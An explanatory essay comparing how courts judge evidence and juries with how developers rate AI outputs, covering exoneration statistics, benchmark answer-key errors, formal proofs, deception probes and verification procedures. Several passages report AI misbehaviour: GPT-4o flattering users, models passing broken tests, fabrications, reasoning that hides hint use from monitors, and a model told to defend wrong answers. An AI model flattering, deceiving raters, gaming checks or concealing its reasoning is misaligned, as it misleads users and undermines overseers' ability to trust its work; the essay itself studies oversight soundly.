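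Expert re-rating can work well on a small scale. In February 2026, OpenAI posted a model's attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct and had changed its mind about one it had been confident was correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. But leading experts had written these problems and had reason to read the answers, and few outputs get that kind of attention.

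User reports work best for faults that users can see. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them, but they would have had more trouble noticing that a medical guideline was invented.

A court has to rule on a valid appeal, but an outsider who finds a fault also has no right to an answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, audited all of a widely used set of programming tasks and concluded that 15–24% of them were unsolvable. Its author reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

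A developer can check a random sample of approved outputs even if nobody has complained. Courts re-examine a verdict only when someone challenges it, and a prisoner without a lawyer or money may be unable to do so.

### How many convicted people are innocent

Courts seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) made the best-known attempt to estimate how often courts convict innocent people, in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*. They chose death sentences because lawyers, campaigners and courts examine these cases unusually closely.

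American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. San Quentin News' *Study false convictions among death sentences projected at 4.1 percent* lists what happened to them: 943 were executed, 298 died of other causes, 3,449 were still on death row, 2,675 were removed from death row without being exonerated, and 117 (1.6% of the total) were exonerated.

That figure understates the share who were innocent, because the search for mistakes slows down once the threat of execution ends. Most people sentenced to death eventually have their sentence changed to life imprisonment, and Gross and colleagues found that their chance of exoneration then drops sharply.

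Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. It counts each person only for the time under observation, which here means the time under threat of execution. Suppose 1,000 people are on death row and 10 are exonerated in the first decade. After that decade, 490 others get life sentences, leaving 500 on death row. Ten of those 500 are exonerated in the second decade. The raw rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. But the chance of exoneration is 1% in the first decade and 2% in the second, so for someone who stays on death row through both, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

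The same reasoning, applied to the real dates, gave an estimate that 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed under sentence of death indefinitely. The estimate assumes that people who left death row would have been exonerated at about the same rate as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues regard 4.1% as a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, since even a long search misses some innocent people. At that rate, about 307 of the 7,482 people would be innocent, and courts and governors had identified about two in five of those 307.

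The result does not apply to convictions in general. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of prison sentences (National Geographic, *How many people are wrongly convicted*, 2014). The Austin Chronicle's *Death Row Study* (2014) reports that Gross and colleagues decline to extend the figure to the wider system.

The wrongful conviction rate also doesn't measure how well jurors tell guilt from innocence. Suppose 4.1% of convicted people are innocent. If 90% of the people tried were guilty, juries would be only 2.6 times as likely to convict a guilty defendant as an innocent one. If 70% were guilty, they would be 10 times as likely. Mediocre juries could therefore have the same error rate as careful ones if prosecutors were more selective about the cases they brought to them.

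### Judging juries by their agreement with judges

Because the truth is so rarely available, researchers have mostly compared juries with trial judges. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected data on more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s. They asked the judge in each criminal trial how he would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 80% of cases where the jury reached a verdict. The National Center for State Courts repeated the comparison with 290 trials in 2000 and 2001 and found 77% agreement. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues describe this as essentially the same rate as almost 50 years earlier.

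Both figures are less impressive than they look, because judges and juries each favour conviction in most cases and would agree 62% of the time by chance. In most disagreements, the jury was also more lenient. In the newer data, the jury acquitted in 17.6% of cases where the judge would have convicted, and convicted in 5.5% where the judge would have acquitted.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out what agreement implies about accuracy. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

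a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 + √(2a − 1)).

With a = 0.77, p is about 0.87, and with a = 0.80 it is about 0.89. The equation also has a second solution, in which the judge and the jury are each wrong about 87% or 89% of the time. The agreement rate can't rule this out, and Spencer simply picks the higher value of p.

The more serious problem is that the judge and the jurors are not independent, because they heard the same witnesses and lawyers. If the defence lawyer never looked for an alibi witness, both may convict an innocent defendant, and that case will count as a success in the agreement rate. Researchers would struggle even to spot such cases in the files. *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions in Europe, left inadequate defence out of its list of causes because the failures are typically omissions that leave little trace.

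The next table shows how much this matters, assuming that judge and jury agree in 77 of 100 cases and that each is right in half of the 23 disagreements.

| Cases where both are wrong | Cases where both are right | Accuracy of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 86.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 78.5% |
| 20 | 57 | 68.5% |

The first row is close to what independent mistakes would produce. Spencer therefore concludes that 87% probably overstates accuracy. If judges are somewhat more accurate than juries, as he thinks likely, juries' true accuracy is lower still.

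Spencer also estimated the two kinds of error separately, using stronger assumptions and the judges' and jurors' assessments of the strength of the evidence. Juries in the newer study convicted about 86% of guilty defendants and 25% of innocent ones, and about one conviction in ten was wrong. A conviction therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, between the 2.2 for one human persuader and the 5.3 for two in the experiments with student debaters. The estimates are imprecise (the 25% has a standard error of 7 percentage points), and the trials were not a representative sample. The study included Los Angeles and Washington because their juries often failed to reach a verdict.

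A "correct" verdict can mean one that applies the law correctly or one that gets the facts right. If a jury acquits a guilty defendant because the prosecution had too little evidence, it has applied the law correctly but got the facts wrong. Spencer's formula works for either meaning, but only factual accuracy is relevant to a rater deciding whether a proof is valid.

These estimates support the second premise of the argument from juries, that verdicts carry information about the facts. But that support depends mostly on the assumption that judges and juries do not make the same mistakes too often.

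### Why tried cases are unusual

The cases that juries decide are also unlike most disputes. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained this with a simple model of settlement. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant disagree over a sum J, and a trial would cost them C in total. The plaintiff thinks she will win with probability P₁, while the defendant thinks she will win with probability P₂. Ignoring the cost of settling, they go to trial only if

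(P₁ − P₂) × J > C.

If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost $30,000, the two sides go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. When the evidence is overwhelming, both sides expect nearly the same result and settle. Trials therefore tend to involve close disputes, where well-informed people can disagree. In the simplest version of the model, where both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly well, plaintiffs win about half of the trials, even if they deserve to win 90% of all disputes.

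A win rate near 50% is therefore no evidence that juries guess. Criminal trials need not follow the same pattern, since prosecutors drop weak cases and the two sides have very different stakes. Juries in Kalven and Zeisel's data convicted 68% of the time.

This selection probably makes juries look worse than they are. A jury that is right in 80% of close cases might be right in nearly all cases if it also heard the obvious ones. AI raters usually receive a mixture of easy and hard outputs, so the same accuracy would show less skill. To compare juries and raters fairly, a researcher would have to test the raters on outputs that informed reviewers disagree about.

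### Proofs that a computer can check

AI developers can learn the truth much more often than courts can, at least for tasks with automatic tests or known answers. For example, a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean, without anyone having to judge whether the argument sounds convincing.

Formal proofs are useful for checking AI-written mathematics, but much of OpenAI's largest release of mathematics lacks them. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026)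 reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Human readers have to check whether the rest are right.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

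The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. Like the 1.6% of death sentences that ended in exoneration, this figure includes only the problems people found, in this case within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Finding mistakes may take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. These readers are among the most qualified raters such outputs could have.

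Lean checks that the conclusion of a formal proof follows from a formal statement of the problem, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. A formal proof also does not show that a result is new or interesting.

Still, the share of mathematics that a computer can check is growing quickly. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. He assumes that a research paper would take 20 times as long per page, so a 166-page proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 would have needed 132,800 hours. OpenAI formalised it in 17 hours. DNA testing similarly revealed the truth in some old court cases, but only where the culprit had left biological traces that someone had kept.

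### Mistakes in the answer key

Known answers can be wrong too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for testing AI models. In May 2026, its maintainer reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the organisation corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which is 42% in total. Some of the mistakes counted against the models had been errors in the answer key. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

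Programming tests have similar faults. OpenAI stopped using one popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). It then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

For the audit, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Models then investigated each one by reading the code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming their own opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. They identified 249 as broken. The 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed in the same depth, so some of them may be broken too.

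Some tests rejected working programs because they required details that the instructions didn't mention. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. The engineers named insufficient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the models did so in 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total.

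Such errors distort any measurement of raters. Suppose a rater decides whether answers are right or wrong, and her true accuracy is a. If a share k of the answer key is wrong and her mistakes are unrelated to the key's, her measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)k.

A rater who is right 90% of the time would score 66% against a key with 30% errors. A second rater who makes all the same mistakes as the key, and is right on 90% of the other items, would score 93%, but her true accuracy would be 63%. A developer who trusted the key would prefer the second rater, for the same reason that a jury looks accurate to a judge who shares its mistakes.

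### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Even with a perfect answer key, a developer can measure raters' accuracy only on the tasks the key covers. To trust ratings of research plans or long medical reports, which have no answer key, the developer has to assume that raters are about as accurate there as on the measured tasks.

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. The same raters then judge research plans, half of which are sound. If their accuracy carries over, an approved plan has a 90% chance of being sound. But if they still approve 90% of sound plans and now approve 40% of unsound ones, that chance is only 69%. The developer would see more approvals in the second case and might conclude that the plans had improved.

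Raters are likely to do worse on uncheckable tasks, partly because what makes a task checkable often makes it easier to rate. A rater who is unsure about a program can run it, but may have to wait two years to see a research plan fail.

The model's mistakes may also differ in kind from the wrong answers that developers plant to measure raters. A program rewarded by tests gets nothing if it fails, however good it looks, whereas training that rewards research plans by their ratings favours mistakes that raters approve. The planted answers usually come from neither process. Somebody had to know that they were wrong, so they may leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

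Courts face the same difficulty. DNA tests reveal the truth in cases with biological evidence, often rapes and murders by strangers, but those cases are little guide to how juries handle fraud. Spencer argues more generally that the correct verdict is known only in untypical cases, and that it is hard to generalise from them.

Researchers can test part of the assumption by training a model on ratings alone, using tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from the model and the raters, and use them only to measure the result. The training experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues followed this design. These experiments address the second reason for doubt, since the model has an incentive to produce mistakes that raters approve. They can't address the first, because reading questions and competition problems still have short, definite answers.

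OpenAI's manuscripts could provide another test. Mathematicians could read those that have no formal proof yet and estimate how likely each one is to be correct. Researchers could then compare the estimates with the results as the company adds formal proofs and withdraws faulty papers. But a formal proof can only confirm a correct result. If formalisation fails, the argument may be wrong or the work may just be unfinished. The formal proofs would therefore show how many correct manuscripts the readers had believed, but measuring how often they approved faulty ones would depend on errors that somebody happened to find. Exonerations have the opposite limitation, because they reveal wrongful convictions but not wrongful acquittals.

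For now, failing a test on checkable tasks should carry more weight than passing one. A rater who approves many wrong programs even when she can run them is unlikely to do better with research plans. A rater who catches nearly all the wrong programs has passed a useful first test, but her false-approval rate could still be several times higher on research plans.

### Undoing a wrong decision

A court can usually correct one verdict without changing any others. It can order a new trial or release a prisoner, although it can't give back the years he spent in prison. OpenAI can also correct its 722 AI-generated math manuscripts individually. It plans to publish each correction as a new version and keep the old one public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Someone who relied on a faulty proof can then see what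 changed.

However, withdrawing a manuscript doesn't change the model that wrote it. If raters taught a model to cite medical guidelines that don't exist, deleting one bad answer leaves the habit in place. The developer can't fix it by reversing a single rating either, because the habit comes from thousands of ratings that the reward model has combined. The developer has to collect better ratings and train again, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Retraining can also change behaviour that was fine before, so the developer has to repeat its other tests.

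When retraining works, it corrects every future answer at once. Courts find it much harder to correct many cases together. After a Massachusetts chemist, Annie Dookhan, admitted to falsifying drug tests, the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 cases in 2017, about five years after her misconduct became public. Lawyers had to trace the affected defendants case by case. A developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't recall answers people have already acted on or copies others have downloaded.

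## Rules for witnesses and inspection of models

Retraining a model after its mistakes are discovered is slow, so a developer would rather keep raters from approving wrong outputs. Courts try to prevent similar errors with rules about what witnesses may say and what each side must disclose. Few of these rules have a full counterpart in AI rating, but a developer can question and inspect a model in ways that no court could use on a person.

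### What the rules of evidence guard against

Before testifying in the solvent case, each toxicologist must swear or affirm that she will tell the truth. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) require wording "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". A witness who then lies can go to prison for perjury.

The rules rely on the other side to ask questions. An expert may state an opinion without first describing the data behind it, but the opposing lawyer can demand the data in cross-examination. Some evidence requires advance notice. For example, a prosecutor who wants to mention a defendant's other crimes must normally tell the defence in writing before trial and explain why the law allows it. Separate rules of procedure cover experts' reports.

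| Court rule | Failure it is meant to prevent | Counterpart in AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Oath and perjury law | Deliberate lies | No personal penalty; the developer can lower the reward for lies that someone detects |
| Cross-examination | Opinions with weak or hidden support | Partial: a rater can question the model, but usually without an informed opponent's help |
| Disclosure before trial | Surprise evidence that nobody has time to check | Usually none |
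| Rule 403 (exclusion of misleading evidence) | Relevant material that misleads more than it informs | Partial: the developer can filter outputs or limit their length |
| Rule 702 (screening of experts) | Opinions from unqualified people or unreliable methods | Partial: the developer can first test the model on questions with known answers |

The oath has the weakest counterpart, because a model has no liberty or career to lose. An oath also doesn't prevent false statements that the witness believes. The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained on Old Bailey cases often treated their own fabrications as true, so a penalty for deliberate lying might not have prevented those fabrications.

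A developer could easily copy courtroom disclosure by giving raters a model's sources in advance, but a rater with three minutes per response would have no time to read them.

Kenton and colleagues' word limit on critiques worked a little like Rule 403, since it kept out extra length that swayed the experimental judge without informing it. A filter could also remove flattery, in line with the proposal for a mediator to screen debaters' arguments. Deciding what else to remove is harder. A confident tone misleads when the answer is wrong but helps when it is right, and a developer who can't tell which answers are right can't weigh the two effects.

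### How well courts screen experts

Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show the trial judge that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on enough facts, that the methods are reliable, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that each of these must be more likely true than not.

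*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafted the change, explains that many federal courts had applied the earlier version poorly. That version made thin data and misapplied methods grounds for excluding expert testimony, but those courts left them for the jury to weigh. The reporter's digest of case law also indicated that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases.

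A draft ban on overstatement by expert witnesses failed. The Justice Department opposed it, and some committee members feared endless arguments over words such as "definitely". The reporter notes that a properly qualified opinion has less effect on the fact-finder, which gives experts a reason to overstate. Raters who prefer confident answers give a model the same incentive.

In its official note on the amendment, the committee warns that jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods, or to notice when her conclusions go further than those methods allow. Courts screen experts partly because they doubt that jurors can judge them unaided. Juries are therefore a better precedent for rating model outputs that someone competent has already screened than for rating unscreened ones.

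The amendment's effect is unclear. CRA, a consultancy that counts rulings on experts in patent-damages cases, found no material effect on how often judges exclude them. But Mickus, Gray and colleagues, who favour the amendment, argue in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* that as many as ten federal appeal courts now apply the rule as its drafters intended. Both could be right, because if lawyers stop offering their weakest experts, judges may exclude the same share of a better group. Neither finding shows whether the testimony juries hear is correct.

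### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

Even a qualified expert with a sound method may favour the client. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

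The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the participants were experienced practitioners from several states, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the bias. Its *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures. This suggests that bias could be a serious problem in rating research plans and long reports, where most of the criteria are subjective.

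Psychologists call this bias adversarial allegiance. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* explains that it can affect an expert's thoughts and feelings as well as her behaviour. She may therefore sincerely hold a slanted opinion and keep her oath. In real cases, lawyers also choose their experts, presumably preferring those they expect to agree with them, which probably adds to the slant.

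A trial partly corrects for the slant by letting jurors hear a second expert who leans the other way. The court can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, whom both sides may cross-examine. A developer can imitate this by getting a second opinion from a model that gains nothing from the verdict. Murrie and colleagues' result suggests that the developer should also avoid telling that model whose output it is checking or what conclusion the developer hopes for.

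### Whether anyone can cross-examine a model

American courts are considering how to handle AI output that a party shows a jury without an expert to explain it. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) worried that a program's unreliability may be hard to detect and wrote that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". Its draft Rule 707 would hold such output to the standards for expert testimony. The party offering it would have to notify the other side and ordinarily provide a human expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.

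Public comments on an earlier draft were mixed, and the committee recommended no action for now. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect. Still, the draft shows that the committee did not want jurors to judge AI output unaided, as raters would have to under the argument from juries.

The committee's examples were programs that compare artworks or recognise faces. A rater can cross-examine a language model in the sense that it can answer as many questions as the rater wants to ask. But the rater has to know what to ask, and people who questioned dishonest consultants in the New York University experiment often struggled with this. The methods below depend less on finding the right question.

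### Repeated and separate questions

A lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts her testimony, but the witness remembers what she said and may have prepared an explanation. A developer can ask a model the same question in a hundred fresh sessions, with no memory carried between them. If the model makes up a detail in one session, it will often make up a different one in the next. Suppose it invents a citation by choosing at random among 20 plausible ones. The chance that five sessions all produce the same citation is 1 in 160,000, whereas a model that had learned the real source would name it nearly every time.

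In the 2026 experiment by Wei and colleagues, the prosecutors recognised more of their own inventions when asked outside the original conversation, which gives some support for asking there. But repeating a question exposes only guesses, because a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may give that dose a hundred times.

A developer can also question copies of a model separately. Courts similarly use Rule 615 to keep witnesses out of the courtroom so that they cannot adjust their stories to each other's testimony. But witnesses may have talked before the trial, while two copies of a model can start with no contact at all. One copy could summarise a study without being told which conclusion the other is using it to support. If the second copy's account of the study is much more favourable, the rater can check the points where the two accounts differ.

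Agreement between copies of a model is much weaker evidence, because they share the same gaps in knowledge. Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one widely used set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

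### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer can read these steps. The nearest equivalent for an expert witness would be a private diary of how she reached her opinion. The steps sometimes reveal a problem that isn't apparent from the answer, as happened with the Old Bailey prosecutors.

But the written steps may not describe how the model reached its answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful to that process. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions and examining cases where a model had evidently used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The hints were artificial and the models are now old. In September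 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is sound. Suppose 10 in 100 answers rely on an improper shortcut, and the reasoning admits this in a quarter of those cases. About 8% of the answers without an admission still rely on the shortcut. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks clean could make this worse, because the model would then write its reasoning, like its answers, to win approval.

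Developers can also examine the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, called activations. A simple tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations, h, while a model gives honest and dishonest responses, and then fit weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for dishonest responses and low for honest ones.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on a Llama model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with a 95% detection rate would flag about 95 deceptive responses and about 1,000 honest ones in every 100,000, so only about 9% of its flags would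 be correct.

A probe for deception also cannot detect an honest mistake. A probe for truth would be more useful to raters, but it faces a difficulty that Harris and colleagues trace to 2021 work by Christiano and colleagues. A model may represent both what is true and what a human judge would conclude from the evidence. These match on questions people can answer, the only ones researchers can label reliably. A probe trained on those labels could therefore track the judge's conclusions instead of the truth, and its errors would appear only on outputs raters can't check.

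### Changing what the model is rewarded for

A court can appoint a neutral expert, but it can't change what the parties' experts want. A developer can change what a model's reward depends on, for example by rewarding an honest confession separately from the answer. In 2026, Harris and colleagues instead tried keeping the biased rewards and telling the model about the bias. Besides the arithmetic experiment described earlier, they trained a small model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing.

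A grader model rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The original model, before any training on slanted articles, reached 82.0% with the same request, so the labels undid slightly less than half of the damage. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected its ratings. The method is least useful against errors that nobody has noticed, because the developer has to know each article's slant to label it.

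### Rejecting what nobody can check

A court must usually decide for one side. If the evidence in the solvent case is evenly balanced, the worker loses because he has the burden of proof. A rater doesn't owe anyone a decision, so a developer can choose where to place the burden. It can tell raters to approve an output unless they find a fault, or to reject it unless they can confirm that it is right.

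Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are correct. A rater has the skill to check 400 of the 1,000, and 70% of those 400 are correct. Among the outputs she can check, she approves 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| Rule for the 600 outputs she can't check | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
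| Approve | 672 | 192 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Reject | 252 | 12 | 9 | 95% |

Rejecting by default makes approval six times as informative, at the cost of 420 correct outputs.

Zhang and colleagues' September 2026 paper turns this default into an exact procedure. The reviewer rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, and also if she runs out of time before enough checks have passed. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check, and c the lowest probability that the reviewer carries out a check correctly. Allowing for her mistakes, a false claim passes with probability at most

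q′ = 1 − c(1 − q).

Her evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q′. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, she accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%.

This works because, when a claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/q′ with probability at most q′ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds whatever the model says and however it adapts to earlier questions. That would be a great advantage in training, where a false-approval rate measured today may be out of date after another thousand updates.

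The guarantee can require many checks. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, one random check has a 1/100 chance of catching a single conflict. If the reviewer does 90% of her checks correctly, q′ is 0.991, and she needs 332 passed checks to reach the threshold of 20. If she has time for only 20 checks, she must reject every schedule, including the perfect ones. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because even a flawless reviewer would miss a single conflict in 82% of 20-check reviews.

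More time alone doesn't solve the problem, because each extra check is another chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake. To guarantee that 90% of correct schedules survive about 300 checks, the reviewer could make only about one error in 2,800 checks, even if the model answered every question perfectly. Random checks are also inefficient. Going through the whole list twice takes 200 checks, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on each check would have at most a 1% chance of missing a given conflict both times.

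The procedure works better when one small check can expose an error anywhere in the output. For example, suppose an output gives C as the product of two large grids of numbers, A and B. The reviewer picks a random list x of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × x) with C × x. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the grids, yet a wrong C fails the check at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication, given the same total effort.

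| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The small checks nearly halve the risk of a wrong approval and reduce correct approvals by less than three points. But Zhang and colleagues assumed how tiring each method would be for a person instead of testing people. The full multiplication also met both of their targets when they halved its assumed difficulty.

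In the reported simulations, one model defended an answer and another challenged it. In the next table, an answer counts as approved if the experimental judge accepted it and the defending model never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set covering many subjects.

| Questions | Persuader and experimental judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio |
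|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 38% (3 of 8) | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

Between 27% and 75% of the correct answers failed to win approval. On the harder questions, three-quarters of the Claude pair's correct answers failed, while wrong answers won approval slightly more often. These figures show that a sceptical conversation is a poor substitute for checks with a known chance of catching errors, but they don't test the guarantee, because the judges chose their own questions and had no fixed threshold for accepting answers.

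In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet also knew that it faced a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, although that figure comes from only 47 answers. The questions that a strong model gets wrong may also be the ones on which a weaker model is easiest to convince.

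Even a sound guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim. If a model could submit a new false claim after each rejection, and each had a 5% chance of acceptance, the reviewer would accept one within 20 attempts about 64% of the time. The limit on the reviewer's errors must also hold when the model presents accurate records in a confusing way, which her average success rate doesn't establish. Creative work and contested judgments may have no suitable checks.

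The default also affects what the model learns to produce in training. Giving uncheckable outputs no reward pushes the model toward work that people can check. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues in which a related kind of training made solutions easier for people in a hurry to verify. But the model would also learn to avoid correct ideas that nobody can confirm yet, and some of these may be among the most valuable. A developer could limit this loss by leaving uncheckable outputs out of the training data instead of scoring them as failures, and by sending the most promising ones to experts.
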